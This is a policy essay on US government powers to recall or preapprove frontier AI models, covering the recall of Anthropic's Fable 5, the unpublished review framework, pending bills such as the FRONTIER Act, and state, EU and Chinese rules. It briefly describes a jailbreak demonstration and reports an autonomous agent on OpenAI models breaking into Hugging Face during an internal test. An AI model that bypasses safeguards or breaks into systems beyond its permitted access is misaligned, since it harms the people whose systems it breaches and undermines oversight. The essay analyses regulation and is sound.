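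The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company described it as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before Fable 5's launch, government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups had spent weeks attacking its safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

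This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted the recall reversed, and officials may have had information they didn't share with the company. But Anthropic's wider argument doesn't depend on the details of the case. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If that's right, and one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, officials could recall any frontier model and would need some other basis for choosing which ones.

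Anthropic had little chance of a formal appeal because the 2018 export control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The company complied, called the order a misunderstanding, and said it was working to restore access. It released a successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1.

Anthropic supported the power itself, writing in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

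The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The order removed a product from the domestic market only because the company couldn't reliably tell its American users from its foreign ones. A company with such controls would cut off foreign users and keep selling to Americans, so if developers adopted them, the government would lose much of its power to take products off the domestic market this way.

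### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

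This went further than the June 2 order, which asks for early access and for help in choosing partners. The order does not ask developers to withhold a finished model from the public until officials are satisfied.

The order gave agencies 60 days to write the details. On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had still not published it by September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

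What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk."
- It excludes open models, and expressly does not restrict them once a developer has released them.
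- During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also asked developers to submit models that were nearly ready for the public instead of early versions. This makes the tests more relevant, since the safeguards will be close to final. But by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

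The review excludes open models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing the model's weights. This is the same gap as in the 2025 rule on exporting weights. On June 12 the government could get Fable 5 switched off within hours because Anthropic held the only copies.

The framework may contain little to hide. A commentary in Semafor observes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. It suggests that officials have no reliable way to certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to show them what is coming. Some secrecy makes sense for that purpose, because foreign intelligence services could learn from a published cyber benchmark which attacks American officials worry about. But that reason doesn't explain why the definitions, deadlines and names of the responsible officials are also secret.

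### Is this a licensing system?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He accepts that no single step created a license, but says officials now set the standards for a frontier model, decide who gets early access and tell the developer when it may go on general sale. He reads the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

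People other than the administration's opponents also use this description. Dean Ball, whose proposal to regulate companies by their spending is described above, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had really created an involuntary preapproval system. On the day Trump signed the order, Kristian Stout welcomed its rejection of mandatory licensing but warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the review could become *de facto* gatekeeping.

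The events of June fit the definition of a license fairly well. On June 12 the government showed that it could withdraw a model from sale. GPT-5.6 looks like a case of permission before release, since OpenAI was ready to launch it, officials asked the company to wait, and OpenAI launched it broadly after they agreed.

It is harder to show that OpenAI had to wait. Conner is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, which is plausible. But within days of the June 2 order, apparently before the action against Anthropic, OpenAI had promised to cooperate. It may also have wanted good relations with a major customer. The best evidence would come from a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. If officials then did nothing, the system would be voluntary.

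Still, the risk of punishment can be enough to make a company treat a request as an order. The letter of June 12 took effect at once, gave no details and left no ordinary way to challenge it in court. A developer with billions of dollars in sales at stake would be reckless to assume that it won't get a similar letter. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the situation of the few American companies that sell access to the most capable closed models. It doesn't fit developers of open models, and Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out too.

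The arrangement lacks nearly all the features that made older licensing systems workable. Drug companies and aircraft manufacturers know in advance what regulators expect, and they get reasons for a refusal. The framework, as reported, includes at most one of the *Freedman* safeguards for licensing speech, a deadline. As an example of possible abuse, Conner says officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leave out the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody.

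### The bills in Congress

Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Several bills would do something similar. The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026); two Broadband Breakfast profiles of lawmakers, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026); Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*; and a newsletter survey by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*.

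| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | An imminent catastrophic risk from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Secretary of commerce | Development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A serious incident involving a system that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | Department of Homeland Security | Operation of the system |
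| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The planned release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | An evaluation of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Models it finds dangerous |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Training above a computing threshold | Department of Energy | Release of a model that the developer has not submitted for testing |
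| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Operating as an AI company | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | The company's right to operate, and the release of high-risk systems |

Only the MONITOR Act and Jayapal's charter are full licensing proposals. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, announced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in government testing before release. This requirement amounts to a license only if the department can block a model that does badly.

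In September 2026, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft legislation would require the government to get a court order to block a model, based on evidence of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties.

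The conditions that trigger a law can easily exclude the kind of incident it is meant to address, as the AI Kill Switch Act shows. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the break-in, which started during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

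### An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If the secretary of commerce thought such a risk was imminent, the process would run as follows:

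1. The secretary issues a provisional order, stating its preliminary basis and what would end it. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it.
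3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. To continue, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

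The bill would have improved on the letter of June 12 in most respects. Anthropic would have received written reasons, the evidence behind them and an end date for the order. The bill also requires the secretary to send every order to Congress within three days. It covers internal use as well, which a rule on public release would not.

The bill's weak point is how long a developer must wait for a court to review an order. A developer can challenge the Act's constitutionality immediately, but no court can consider whether the evidence supports an order until the order becomes final. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days on a preliminary determination alone. After that, the developer has to sue, and the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. *Freedman* required the censor both to go to court and to prove its case. If courts decide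 that a model's output is speech, this part of the bill would probably be the first to be challenged, and Anthropic's proposal to start with a judge would be much safer.

The bill would also make its procedure the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other such action. But this limit applies only when the government gives that reason. The jailbreak that Anthropic described had exposed some minor software flaws, a harm far short of 50 deaths. The Commerce Department could repeat the June order on ordinary national security grounds and argue that the new procedure didn't apply, which would give officials more freedom to act against a model if they claimed it was less dangerous.

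An emergency order also works poorly on open models. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and it covers modified versions of the model. But it does not bind an unrelated person who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would regulate

The rest of the bill sets duties that apply whether or not there is an emergency. These duties increase with the company's size, measured over three years.

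| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" with continuing access |

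The bill does create a license, but it is for the inspectors. A verification organization must show the government that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are good enough. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the secretary, who can then consider an emergency order. This is a reasonable way to work around the shortage of government experts. It resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that the inspectors are more independent of the company.

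These organizations apply a vaguer standard, under which a developer has reduced its risks enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FDA makes a similar judgment about a drug, but it has trial results for a particular disease. Someone assessing a general-purpose model would have to weigh the benefit to millions of users against a small and unknown chance of mass death.

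The bill has the supercomputer problem. It lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them, after a review at least every two years. As training gets cheaper, developers could therefore build models as capable as the weakest ones initially covered without having any duties under the Act. The thresholds suit a law aimed at the leading developers, but not one aimed at models that can help make a pathogen.

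The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its main rules and take public comment on them. The two rounds of White House review alone can take that long, so the rules would be late unless the White House moved faster.

### Status in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and was referred to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan. In November Trahan's office outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter laws. The AI Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft. Jayapal had published her charter proposal on October 1 as a framework, not a bill.

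The midterm elections in November improved the chances that Congress will pass some law on frontier models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. To pass an ordinary bill, they would still need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes with everyone present, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In its forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

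Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their external auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Like the June order, this sets a deadline, but compliance is voluntary.

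### Duties without a license: the states and the European Union

California and New York have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier models, but neither requires a license. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to describe their safety tests when they release a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

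The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute the original FRONTIER Act was meant to displace. The bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That mattered because the bill's federal replacements would not have existed for at least six months, possibly longer.

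Like other disclosure rules, SB 53 can't stop a release. It is useful because it creates a record of what companies promised. If a company promised in its plan to keep a model's weights secure and then didn't, the state could fine it for breaking the plan, and a court or journalist could compare the plan with what happened.

The European Union requires more of developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents, but it doesn't have to wait for the Commission's response before selling the model.

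These duties began in August 2025, and the Act let the Commission start enforcing them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is similar to the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, but easier to use because the Commission doesn't have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. European regulators can therefore already remove an American developer's model from their market for safety reasons, even though the Act doesn't require developers to get a license.

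### China's filing system

China comes closest to routine licensing. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator calls this filing, but it is a license under the definition used here, because the regulator examines the service first and the company can't launch until the filing is accepted.

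A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company must test. The company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should not answer. On another list, of questions it should answer about sensitive subjects such as Chinese politics and history, it may refuse no more than 5 percent. This limit on refusals is sensible, because a model could otherwise pass every safety test by refusing to answer anything.

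The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, or about 15 a month. During that time, the industry was releasing models that only the best American models surpassed. So a state can examine AI services one at a time before they launch without halting development.

China's system is much less useful as evidence that licensing reduces catastrophic risk. The first risk on its list is content that violates "core socialist values," and most of the tests concern what a model says about politics, discrimination or personal rights. The system is also aimed at public services, so a company can train a model of any size for research or internal use without filing. Chinese developers have also published the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download.

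### Does licensing protect large companies?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the AI market in a few companies and make it less safe. If thousands of applications depend on the same two or three licensed models, one flaw can affect all of them. Guha and colleagues likewise warn that licensing can keep out competitors. Established companies can afford lawyers and tests, and they may also shape the standards to suit themselves. The House committee saw this kind of regulatory capture in the FAA's dealings with Boeing.

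Stout warned that the review could favor incumbents, and the unpublished framework supports this worry. According to Axios, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, while companies it did not invite didn't know what it contained. A newcomer can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers. The few trusted partners who get a model early also gain weeks of practice with it before their competitors.

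Supporters of regulation can partly reply that the bills' duties apply only above high spending thresholds, so they cost the leading companies more than those trying to catch up. A company that only just counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act has spent about $333 million a year on AI. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 1.5 percent of that company's AI budget. The same audit would take half the budget of a university laboratory with $10 million, but the bill doesn't require the laboratory to have one.

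Thresholds don't fix the shared flaws that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, though, or make the regulator independent. Very large developers would choose their own verification organizations under the FRONTIER Act, which gives those organizations a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest, require a yearly GAO report on the organizations' independence, and take away an organization's license if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. But it would also protect the organizations from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless a victim can prove willful misconduct, so they wouldn't be liable for carelessness alone.

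The events of June suggest that capture by industry may not be the main danger. The government's first target was a leading company that had cooperated with government testers for weeks and was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk." Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. Licensing can harm large developers as well as favor them, and both problems get worse when the standards are vague and the decisions are secret.

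The FRONTIER Act does more to limit secrecy than to limit political control. It requires the secretary to publish final orders, with some redactions. But the secretary appoints the department's under secretary for AI security and can act without that official's agreement, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time.

Jayapal's framework would limit concentration by barring companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. A company that owned either would also have to stay out of search, social media and several other industries. But the framework would also require Congress to vote on the charter of every AI company worth $1 billion or more, and to vote again every ten years. American states once chartered banks this way, passing a separate act for each one. New York gave up the practice in 1838, partly because legislators had been giving charters to their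 political friends.
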